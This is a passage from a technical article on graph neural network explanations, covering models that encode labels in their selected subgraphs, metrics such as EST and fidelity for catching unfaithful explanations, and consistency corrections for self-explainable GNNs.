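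The theorem only proves that such solutions exist, so Azzolin and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way, with settings that encouraged small explanations. The examples below describe individual runs. DIR is a self-explainable model that keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and EST is a test for explanations that omit relevant evidence.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Explanations EST rejected | What the explanations highlight |
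|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 87% | green and violet nodes for one class, nothing for the other |
| Digit images | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
| Digit images | GSAT | 94.7% | 2% | the digit and some background |
| Film-review sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 50% | punctuation and common function words |
| Film-review sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4% | emotional words |
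| Film-review sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | the whole sentence |

The failure therefore does occur, though not always, and accuracy is of little use in detecting it. Tightening the size limit, which is advised as a way to keep out surplus edges, can also make the model more likely to use a code.

### How often the metrics catch a bad explanation

EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, applies the idea behind prime implicant explanations. It adds random parts of the input back to the explanation $R$ and records the largest change in the model's output:

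$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between outputs. An explanation that passed for every possible $G'$ would contain a prime implicant explanation. Trying them all is impractical, so the test samples some.

Someone who controls a model's training can also deliberately make it produce misleading explanations. Azzolin and colleagues compared the metrics on such models, whose explanations they knew to be wrong. The table shows the percentage of these explanations that each metric rejected for GSAT, with up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. "Swap" replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph.

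| Data | Fid− | Fid+ | RFid− | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| Digit images | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| Sentences | 51 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 62 |

RFid− does badly on the coloured nodes because it removes only edges, while the label depends on the number of nodes of each colour. EST also removes nodes, but a random half of the graph usually has the same majority colour as the whole, so 50 samples often miss the problem. With up to 1,000 samples, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65%.

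A test that rejected everything would score well in this table, so Azzolin and colleagues repeated the comparison on explanations that contained all the relevant evidence. EST rejected at most 7% of these on average for any model. The swap test rejected between 35% and 93%, so its 99% on MUTAG is much less impressive. EST can still reject a good explanation if the model performs badly on an unfamiliar graph, and it can't detect when an explanation includes more than it needs. It rejected none of GSAT's explanations on the sentences because they left nothing out.

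### What remains for post-hoc explainers

A label code works only if the predicting part learns to read it while training together with the selecting part. A post-hoc explainer uses a GNN whose weights are already fixed, so the GNN cannot learn such a code. If the GNN has learned to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, nothing about the violet node alone should make it predict that there are more blue nodes. A low loss then shows that the GNN itself gives this answer on this subgraph.

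For the other class, 0, a tiny subgraph with a low loss can show only the model's default output. The same GNN predicts 0 on the green node alone, because blue is not ahead when there are no red or blue nodes, and it would do the same on the violet node. Similarly, the four-edge model gives "no" a probability of 88% on the empty graph, so almost any irrelevant edge "explains" a "no". Running the model on an empty graph before looking for explanations shows which class needs no evidence.

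When a model adds up evidence, a small subgraph can also contain the right kind of evidence without showing that the model compares totals. In one of Azzolin and colleagues' ordinary training runs on the coloured nodes, GSAT selected roughly one red node for label 0 and one blue node for label 1. Fid− rejected 0.9% of these explanations, and EST rejected 58.7%. A post-hoc search for the smallest sufficient subgraph has the same problem, as the single red edge in the colour-counting test showed.

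A search over many subgraphs can also find one that produces the right label only because it is unlike anything in the training data. Its loss would be as low as that of a genuine explanation.

### Explanations that change when the model runs on them

A self-explainable GNN often doesn't select the same edges again when it receives only the subgraph it selected, though it should if that subgraph contains everything that mattered. In Tai and colleagues' 2026 experiments on BA-2Motifs, the scores of some edges outside the motif changed substantially on the second run, while those of motif edges stayed mostly stable.

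This happens because of message passing. The model scores an edge from the vectors of its end nodes, which depend on the surrounding edges. When the first explanation weakens some of those edges, the vectors change, and the scores can change too. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model has learned stable signals to keep certain edges and drop others, while the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings.

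To test this, they measured how closely the change in an edge's score followed the average change among its neighbours. With a weak size penalty, the correlation was higher for edges outside the motif. As the penalty grew, the correlation for motif edges rose too. At the strongest setting, where accuracy also fell sharply, it could exceed the correlation for the other edges. This fits the idea that too small a budget destabilises even the important edges, although a correlation can't show that the proposed signals exist.

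Their correction multiplies each score $m$ by $1 - \eta\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change between the two runs and $\eta$ sets the strength, and replaces any negative result with 0. With $\eta = 1$, an edge whose score goes from 0.90 to 0.50 gets a corrected score of 0.54, and one that goes from 0.80 to 0.78 gets 0.78, so the steadier edge now ranks first.

Consistency doesn't guarantee that an explanation is relevant. In the coloured-node example, the selecting part finds no red or blue nodes when it receives only the green node, so it selects the green node again.

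### Using several checks together

Many bad explanations that pass one check fail another. In a graph with five red edges and two blue ones, a single red edge preserves the colour-counting GNN's answer, so it passes Fid−. Removing that edge leaves the answer unchanged, so it fails Fid+. Edge $a$ in the four-edge example passes Fid+ but fails Fid−. Requiring an explanation to pass both checks excludes these two, but it also excludes a single nitro group when the molecule has two and either is enough for the prediction.

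Azzolin and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how well Fid− and RFid− work together. If we reject every explanation that fails either test, the rejection rate is at least the higher of the two separate rates and at most their sum. This rule would reject 99–100% of the known-bad GSAT explanations on the digit images and 70–91% on MUTAG, but only 12–23% on the coloured nodes. On the digit images, it would wrongly reject at most about 16% of the explanations that contain all the evidence.

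Adding Fid+ would not fully close that gap. The green node alone preserves the prediction, and removing it leaves the predicting part with no label as input, so the node is both sufficient and necessary by the usual scores. But putting enough blue nodes back next to it changes the prediction, and neither Fid− nor Fid+ measures this effect.
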